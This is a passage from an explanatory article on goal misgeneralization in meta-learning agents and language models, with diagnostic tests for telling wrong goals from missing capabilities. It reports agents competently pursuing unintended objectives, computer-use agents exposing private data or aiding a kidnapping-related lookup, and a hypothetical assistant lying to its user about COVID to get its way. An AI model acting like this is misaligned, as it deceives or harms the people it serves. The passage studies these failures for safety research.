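The penalties were enough to work out the right order. If the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the anti-expert visits the spheres in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, the first sphere earns a point and rules nothing out. The penalty at sphere 3 shows that 1 and 3 are not neighbours in the cycle, which leaves six of the 12 possible cycles. The penalty at sphere 5 leaves two, and the penalty at sphere 2 leaves only the correct one. An ideal learner that considered all 12 cycles possible would therefore know the order after four spheres, with a score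 of −2.

### Why following was the better inference in training

The expert's order was always right in training, so a penalty usually meant that the agent had made a mistake of its own, such as entering a sphere it should have gone around. The right response was then to follow the expert more closely. An agent that had learned this could also interpret every penalty it received beside the anti-expert as its own mistake. This explanation fits the behaviour, but neither paper tested it. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the visit was rewarded, but other parts of the network may have responded to the penalties.

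Following also had to earn more than experimenting, and the researchers arranged the training so that it did. They measured how much the agent gained from the expert with the score

$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\,\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

where $E$ is the expert's score. The agent scores $A_{\text{full}}$ when the expert is present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ when it leaves halfway and $A_{\text{solo}}$ when it is absent. An agent that ignores the expert has a CT near 0. One that follows but can't remember has a CT near 0.75, and one that does both perfectly has a CT near 1.

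In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember what the expert had shown it, and finally to manage alone. In that last stage, it tried different orders of the spheres until it found the right one, then completed the cycle more efficiently than the expert did, and its CT fell back towards 0. To keep the main agent from reaching this stage, Bhoopchand and colleagues adjusted the difficulty automatically, widening the range of tasks when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowing it when CT fell below 0.75. They say they did this for expediency, because they were studying imitation.

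The same kind of network, with the same reward input, can therefore learn to experiment when its training tasks make that worthwhile. The main agent may never have learned to experiment. In one plotted episode without a partner, it could not solve the task, which makes it harder to tell whether it failed because it had the wrong goal or because it lacked the capability. Agents trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres, much as Norman and Clune's agents learned to stay still when exploring lost them reward.

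*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's goal as following the red agent, which is the partner in the videos. The longer paper describes it as imitating a demonstration. This fits better, because Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent repeated a wrong path even after the partner had left. It is still unclear whether the agent remembers a route or an order of spheres. Moving the spheres when the partner leaves would distinguish the two, but the researchers did not try this.

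### Training on tasks that separate the objectives

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a variety of partners, including some that are clumsy and some that have other goals, so that it learns whom to copy. They did not test this, but Shah and colleagues tested a similar remedy in the video game CoinRun. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run there, and typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When the training coins could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to collect coins wherever they were.

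Two objectives that agree in short training episodes can also diverge in longer test episodes. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no points but destroyed monsters on contact. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting many shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later part of the game without monsters, and it switched to apples.

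In CoinRun and the monster game, the rewarded objective is the same in every episode, so the agents don't have to infer it as a meta-learner does. The results show only that modest variety in training can be enough if it separates the true goal from its proxy. Designers may not know which variety they need, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary to choose training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These tend to be situations where the goal and proxy require different behaviour, and training on them reduced goal misgeneralization. Choosing the situations with the lowest return instead can fail, because even the best policy earns little in some of them.

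### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also describe a language model that inferred the wrong objective from its prompt. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Every example has exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asks for the value of each before giving the answer.

They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. It generalized correctly to one and three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8. In another sample, it asked for the value of 8 before calculating 9 − 8.

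Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. All ten examples in the prompt fit this goal, because the computer's first reply in each is a question. The prompt's introduction does not fit it, because it mentions expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and says that the computer gives the value when all variables are known. The model seems to have followed the pattern in the examples rather than this description.

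Gopher may simply have continued the text in the most familiar way, by asking a question after the first request. But it had learned more than a fixed script, because it did not always ask two questions, which would have fit the examples equally well.

The sphere agent's narrow experience came from its meta-training, which never included an unreliable partner. Gopher's came from the ten examples in its context, which all contained unknowns, although it had presumably seen many sums without unknowns in its training text. Broad meta-training therefore doesn't prevent a learner from inferring the wrong objective from a narrow set of examples.

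The Gopher experiment doesn't test whether the model would keep pursuing that objective after seeing evidence against it. The user answers the unnecessary question without objecting, so nothing in the dialogue indicates a mistake. A stronger test would have the user complain, or add a worked example with no unknowns, and then check whether the model kept asking questions. Gopher also dates from 2021, so current models may behave differently.

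### Cases from 2025 and 2026

A full language-model counterpart to the sphere experiment would need a model that infers an objective from its context and keeps pursuing it despite clear evidence that it is wrong. Few controlled experiments of this kind from 2025 or 2026 are known. Recent overviews still rely on older examples, such as the coin experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses to illustrate goal misgeneralization.

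*Institutional AI* (2026) cites the sphere agent and Gopher, but says that the sphere agent learned to follow a colour. This can't be right, because the agent's sensors record the colours of spheres but not of other players.

In the closest recent cases, users stated the objective outright. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studies agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf and describes a pattern called "blind goal-directedness". In one example, OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview posted the first photo in a camera roll to social media, although the photo showed a social security number and credit card details. In another, o4-mini read messages describing a plan to kidnap a child and murder her mother, then looked up the location it had been asked for. Both agents competently carried out requests that, given the context, they should not have. But they had not inferred the objective, so these cases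 reveal little about how a model might infer a wrong one.

The flipped-label experiments come close in a different way, since models sometimes kept giving the usual labels when the examples contradicted them. But those examples conflicted with what the models had learned in pretraining, not with an objective they had inferred earlier in the same context.

### A constructed example: colour and shape

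This invented example shows what a clear case could look like. An RL² agent trains in a room with equal numbers of red balls, red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes, and new objects replace the ones it collects. In each training task, objects of one colour give a reward 90% of the time and objects of the other colour 10% of the time, regardless of shape. In the new task, balls give a reward 90% of the time and cubes 10%, whatever their colour.

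Suppose the first five objects the agent collects are red balls, and all five give a reward. An ideal Bayesian learner with the trained prior now favours red over blue by $9^5$, or 59,049 to 1, so it keeps collecting red objects of both shapes. Half of these are cubes, so red objects give a reward only half the time. As in the earlier two-armed bandit, a success and a failure cancel out, so the odds tend to move in neither direction. In about half of all runs, the agent would collect 55 or more further objects before the odds were even again. It might then switch to blue, which is no better. It earns 0.5 per object on average, while an agent that collected only balls would earn 0.9.

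A learner whose prior included shape would quickly infer the true rule from the rewards. Each red cube that gave no reward would multiply the odds of "balls give reward" against "red objects give reward" by 9.

The agent might collect red objects because it inferred the wrong objective from its early rewards, or because it prefers red. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters could repeat the test with blue balls as the first rewarded objects. If the agent infers its objective from early rewards, it should then collect blue. It should also turn to blue if the first five red balls give no reward, which would show that it was using the rewards and not just repeating its first choice.

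Experimenters should also offer a choice between a red cube and a blue ball. An agent pursuing red would go straight to the cube from different starting points, even if the ball were closer. If it wandered, got stuck or chose at random, the experimenters would have little reason to attribute an objective to it. They would also need to check that the agent can tell balls from cubes, for example by seeing whether it learns to collect balls after a little extra training.

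Observing the agent after a long run of failures would be the most informative test of this explanation. If the agent can only infer colours, enough unrewarded red cubes should make it switch to blue objects of both shapes. If it switched to balls of both colours instead, it would have learned the new rule, and the explanation would be wrong.

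## Is a given failure one of capability or of goal?

Capability misgeneralization (acting incompetently under new conditions) and goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing an unintended objective) are fairly easy to tell apart in a system that always pursues the same objective. But a meta-learner must infer from experience what its current task rewards, so it may pursue the wrong objective because its goal is wrong or because it has misidentified the task, and its actions can look the same in both cases.

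### Three ways to tell the failures apart

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a failure goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little of the intended reward on the new task but still acts in a goal-directed way. To judge goal-directedness, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the system did. It could be an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, or a "device" following some fixed rule $d$ with no aim. The two explanations give the trajectory these probabilities:

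$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are prior probabilities over reward functions and rules. The system counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked this in a small maze where any open square could be the goal. One policy kept walking to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and its path was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the alternative. Another had memorized a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the calculation gave only a 6.7% probability that it was an agent. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

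Shah and colleagues also require the system to be able to do the intended task under the new conditions. They provisionally call a system capable of a task if light tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, gets it to do the task well much faster than training from scratch would. Goal misgeneralization then means that the system has the capabilities the intended goal needs, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

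Their simplest example is a flight-booking assistant that scores flights by price, number of stops and whether they are at night. It has learned weights that fit Alice's past choices but favour expensive night flights. Different weights would make it choose cheap daytime flights, so its failure is one of goal. If Alice wanted to minimize the number of daytime flights, the failure would be one of capability, because the assistant has no feature for that and so no setting of the weights would make it do this.

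The extra condition changes how some failures are classified. The hypothetical agent that collects red objects when only balls give a reward might be unable to tell balls from cubes. It would still head purposefully for red objects, so this could be a goal failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but it would be a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

Both definitions also assume that the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its designers had trained it to be harmless. They list this only as a possible goal failure because OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded harmful answers like this one.

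Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest considering what would happen if the system understood the world better. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts reward. Improving the state model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is biased, a better state model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. They offer this as an illustration of why the distinction matters, not as a formal test.

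Even a simple agent's failure can be hard to classify. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where each key opens one chest and only opening chests earns a reward. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible, but an agent that couldn't judge how many keys it needed might do the same. Sometimes it also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display, which looks more like confusion than competent pursuit of a goal.

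### Why meta-learners strain these criteria

Adapting to a task is itself a capability. A meta-learner may be able to walk, grasp and plan as well as it did in training but fail to infer what the new task rewards. Whether this counts as a capability failure depends on whether inferring the reward is part of the intended task.

The locked bandit agent is a good test of the criteria because its goal is fixed by construction. It maximizes expected reward, and keeps pulling the worse arm only because it is almost certain of the wrong task. If its prior gave the true task even a tiny probability, the agent would soon switch arms. If that change to the prior counts as light tuning, the agent is capable of the intended task, and its behaviour is optimal for a different one. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this would therefore be goal misgeneralization, even though the agent's only mistake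 is a false belief.

In a bandit, the result of Langosco and colleagues' comparison depends on the choice of models. Suppose a learner pulls the first arm ten times in a row. If the only devices are "always pull the first arm" and "always pull the second", each with prior probability 1/2, the device explanation gives this record a probability of 0.5. A common agent model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$. With two equally likely objectives, one point per pull of the first arm or one point per pull of the second, the agent explanation gives the record a probability of only about 0.02, because an agent under this model chooses its preferred arm just 73% of the time. If each pull earns ten points instead, the agent almost always chooses its preferred arm, and the two explanations give the record nearly the same probability. Repeating one action in a bandit is both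 the best way to pursue a goal and what the simplest possible device would do, whereas an agent that reaches the same square of a maze from many starting points is unlike any simple device.

Ngo and colleagues' question also has two answers. Better knowledge of the arms' rewards would fix the agent's behaviour, which suggests a lack of capability. But in their illustration that knowledge is part of the reward model, and a bias in the reward model makes the goal wrong. The agent that followed the anti-expert is hard to classify for the same reason. Understanding the terrain better could let it follow more closely and lose more points, but understanding that partners can be wrong might lead it to stop following.

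Light tuning is hard to define for a learner that normally adapts to each task. Shah and colleagues count prompting as tuning, but an in-context learner always adapts by reading its context, and MAML by taking gradient steps. Longer training might teach a missing skill instead of revealing one that was already there. The comparison with learning from scratch is meant to distinguish these cases, but it can miss a skill the learner already has. Xiong and colleagues' RL² and VariBAD agents often needed longer than untrained agents to learn unfamiliar navigation tasks. By this standard they lacked the capability, though they could evidently walk to a goal.

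One of Shah and colleagues' examples is similarly ambiguous. Their agent never stops learning, and it earns rewards by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left standing. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. They interpret this as the agent pursuing the goal of chopping as fast as possible. The slow recovery could mean that the agent did not yet know how to manage the trees, or only that an almost empty grid gave it little to learn from.

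### Wrong belief or wrong goal?

Another invented example from the same paper shows the ambiguity. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, an AI assistant learns to book restaurant tables when Alice wants to see friends. During the pandemic, it suggests a restaurant again. It may believe that she still prefers restaurants, or its goal may be to book restaurants whatever she prefers. Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID so that she will agree to go out. If it had only been mistaken about her preference, it would have arranged the call.

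When tasks differ in their rewards, a belief about the task is also a belief about what to pursue. Suppose a learner gives task $M$ the prior probability $P(M)$, and $U_M$ is the value it places on what happens to it if the task is $M$. An ideal learner chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_M P(M)\,\mathbb{E}[U_M\mid M,\pi]$$

We can multiply each prior probability by some positive number $c(M)$, rescale the results so they add up to one, and divide each $U_M$ by the same $c(M)$. Every term in the sum then changes by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. The new learner has different beliefs and values but takes the same actions after every possible history.

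For example, one bandit agent might consider both trained tasks equally likely and value all rewards equally. Another might consider the first task nine times as likely as the second but value rewards in the second task nine times as much. No one could distinguish the two agents from a record of their pulls. At the extreme, an agent that assigns the second task zero probability acts like one that considers it possible but places no value on rewards there. The same ambiguity applies to tasks that never appear in meta-training.

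These learners are at least perfectly rational. The ambiguity is much worse if the observer can't assume rationality, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows. The paper describes an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is trivially true because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

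Applied to the sphere agent, the result allows at least three descriptions:

- It pursues following its partner, and plans well.
- It pursues the opposite of following, and always picks the worst action for that purpose.
- It pursues nothing, and follows by reflex.

More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the whole environment.

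Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy must contain about as much information as the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward outputs the policy. Three odd constructions (a planner that ignores rewards, a reward for doing whatever the policy does, and the negative of that reward given to a planner that minimizes reward) add almost nothing to the policy's own description, so they are among the simplest available. A more natural account, in which the agent has a particular goal and particular weaknesses, is probably more complex, and there is always an account of similar complexity with the opposite goal. The argument is only semi-formal because it depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" programming language.

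Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring human preferences from behaviour requires assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself. Researchers who study an artificial agent have more evidence, because they know which tasks it trained on, can change its inputs one at a time and can look at its internal state. They can reasonably assume, for instance, that training made the agent good at something that earned rewards in training.

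### Tests that narrow down the cause

Given that assumption, a series of tests can rule out some explanations, starting with observing the agent and ending with modifying it.

1. Compare the agent with a random policy on the new task. A broken agent usually scores about the same as a random one. A score far below random suggests that working skills are taking the agent somewhere harmful, though a memorized sequence of moves can also do this.
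2. Look for a trained task on which the same behaviour would be nearly optimal. Restricting the search to trained tasks matters, because every behaviour is optimal for a reward that pays for exactly that behaviour. If several candidates fit, the agent should face a choice between them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was mostly pursuing the colour.
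3. Reveal the task. If the agent then acts correctly, its belief was probably wrong and its goal right. A frozen network can't read a task label that it never trained with, so the researchers may have to show it a successful attempt, start it beside the goal or copy in a memory state from another task.
4. Change only the reward signal. In RL² and similar learners, researchers can alter the reward input and leave everything else as it was. An agent that never responds isn't using rewards to decide what to pursue.
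5. Tune the agent lightly on the new task and compare its progress with that of an untrained agent. Fast progress suggests that the skills were already there.
6. Probe the belief state. Researchers can train a simple decoder to read the task from the agent's memory on trained tasks, then apply it on the new one. They should also alter the memory and see whether the behaviour changes, since a network can hold information that it doesn't act on.

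The last precaution is necessary because different parts of an agent can suggest different objectives. In the experiment where an agent ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin, Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. It gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, so anyone inferring the agent's objective from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it.

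No single test separates a wrong belief from a wrong goal. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a trained task will do well by that task's standards, so it passes a test based on those standards, as an agent with a wrong goal would. Telling the agent which task it is in and changing the reward are more useful tests, because they change what the agent should believe without changing what it can do.

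### Applying the tests to five failures

The table applies the tests to five agents from earlier sections. "Calculated" marks results that follow from theory, and "none known" marks tests with no known result.

| Test | Locked bandit agent | RL² ant asked to run backwards | MAML with sparse rewards | Agent that always takes the safe arm | Follower of the anti-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Worse, 0.60 against 0.65 per pull (calculated) | None known | About equal to an untrained policy | Worse if the risky arm pays more (calculated) | Far worse |
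| Near-optimal for a trained task | Yes (calculated) | Yes, if it kept running forwards | It searched only where training goals had been | Yes, whenever the risky arm is worse | Yes, copying was right in training |
| Reveal the task | Switches if told the second arm is better (calculated) | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Change only the reward | Switches after enough failures (calculated) | Did not turn round | None known for the same agent | No effect if only the risky arm changes (calculated) | None known |
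| Light tuning | Switches once its prior includes the true task (calculated) | None known | No improvement, even after 5 million steps | None known | None known |
| Probe the belief state | Certain of the wrong task (calculated) | None known | No memory to probe | Hidden state settled into the same pattern in every task | One neuron responded to spheres whether or not they gave a reward |

Only the bandit agent has a clear diagnosis, a right goal with a wrong belief, and that is because its design is fully known.

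Alver and Precup attribute the ant's failure to a memory that can't represent untrained tasks, but their experiments don't test this. The ant may instead have learned to ignore rewards, or it may not have known how to run backwards. A short period of extra training would help distinguish these explanations. If the ant learned to run backwards much faster than an untrained ant, a missing motor skill would be an unlikely cause of the failure.

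MAML's failure with sparse rewards looks like a failure of capability, specifically exploration, and its score gives little reason to suspect a competing objective. Starting it next to the goal location would show whether it can use a reward once it finds one.

The agent that always takes the safe arm is harder to classify. Its hidden state doesn't vary, which suggests that it forms no belief about the current risky arm. It could be described as assuming that risky arms are bad or as having the goal of taking the safe arm, and nothing in its behaviour so far supports one description over the other. If it switched after being given a few free results from a good risky arm, that would show that it could use the evidence but had never learned to look for it.

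The agent that follows the anti-expert is the strongest candidate for goal misgeneralization, but the evidence is incomplete by Shah and colleagues' own definition. They list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent. With an unreliable partner, the intended task also requires it to work out the right order from rewards and penalties, and they report no tuning experiment that shows it can. If brief training with a mix of good and bad partners taught it to experiment, the label would be well supported. If the training took as long as training a new agent, the failure would be partly one of capability.

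### Agents that state their targets

Failures of capability and failures of goal are easier to tell apart in an agent that specifies the state it is trying to reach. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied such planning agents in a grid world where the player has to find a sword and a shield, in either order, and then defeat a monster. One of these agents, Skipper, generates pictures of future states and chooses one as its next target. About 3% of the pictures showed states that can't exist in the game. Another 5% or so showed states that the agent could no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up, since the player can't drop it.

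Zhao added a network that estimates whether the agent can reach each target and how long it would take. Skipper then aimed at impossible targets much less often and succeeded more often on new grids. Because the targets were explicit, Zhao could count the impossible ones instead of inferring them from the agent's movements.

This method measures only whether an agent's targets are achievable, not whether the agent is goal-directed or has the intended goals. An agent could choose only achievable targets and still pursue something nobody wanted. The method also doesn't transfer directly to RL² or a language model, because neither has a separate list of targets to inspect.

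Zhao nevertheless argues that the added network reduces both kinds of failure. Judging whether a target is reachable is a capability, because it takes knowledge of what the agent can do, and an agent that judges this well is less likely to pursue an unreachable target. Better knowledge of the world can therefore improve an agent's choice of goals as well as its ability to reach them, at least when the bad goals are impossible ones. In Ngo and colleagues' illustration, the bad goal is achievable, so the same kind of knowledge makes the agent better at pursuing it.

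### Has an agent failed if it is optimal for its training tasks?

The locked bandit agent and the agent that takes the safe arm do as well as possible on average across their training tasks. So one could object that they haven't failed, and that the designers tested them on the wrong tasks.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar defence of human irrationality, in which a bias counts as rational because it was the best use of limited thinking in some "ancestral" range of environments. They reply that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that the defence assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The first problem is much smaller for a meta-learner, because its ancestral environments are its training tasks and the designers often know exactly what those were. The second problem remains, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training.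 If red objects had always been rewarded, an agent that pursued red and an agent that pursued reward would both have been optimal, so knowing that an agent is optimal for its training tasks doesn't reveal which goal it has.

The objection identifies the cause correctly, and any remedy has to change the tasks, the prior or what happens after deployment. But Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues judge the agent by the intended objective on the new task, which is also what its users care about. If a robot chef searches badly in a new kitchen, it doesn't help the owner that the same search would have been ideal in the kitchens where it trained. The objection also doesn't cover agents like Norman and Clune's, which stopped exploring even though exploration would have earned more during training.

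### Does the distinction matter if the harm is the same?

A robot that breaks a vase does the same damage whether it was clumsy or pursuing the wrong goal. Classifying a past failure as one of capability or of goal therefore doesn't help measure the harm it caused.

The label is more useful for predicting what the system will do next. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Those accidents can be severe, as when the agent controls heavy machinery, but an incompetent agent has no tendency to seek out the worst outcomes or work around obstacles to them. The sphere agent, for example, did far worse when it competently followed a bad partner than when its view was flipped and it got stuck.

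The remedies also differ. An agent that lacks a skill needs practice. An agent whose beliefs leave out the true task needs a wider range of training tasks or a way to detect unfamiliar ones. An agent with the wrong goal needs training tasks on which the intended goal and the learned one require different actions. A designer who blamed the sphere agent's low score on poor navigation might train it on rougher terrain with the same reliable expert. The agent would then probably follow the anti-expert more closely and reach the wrong spheres sooner.
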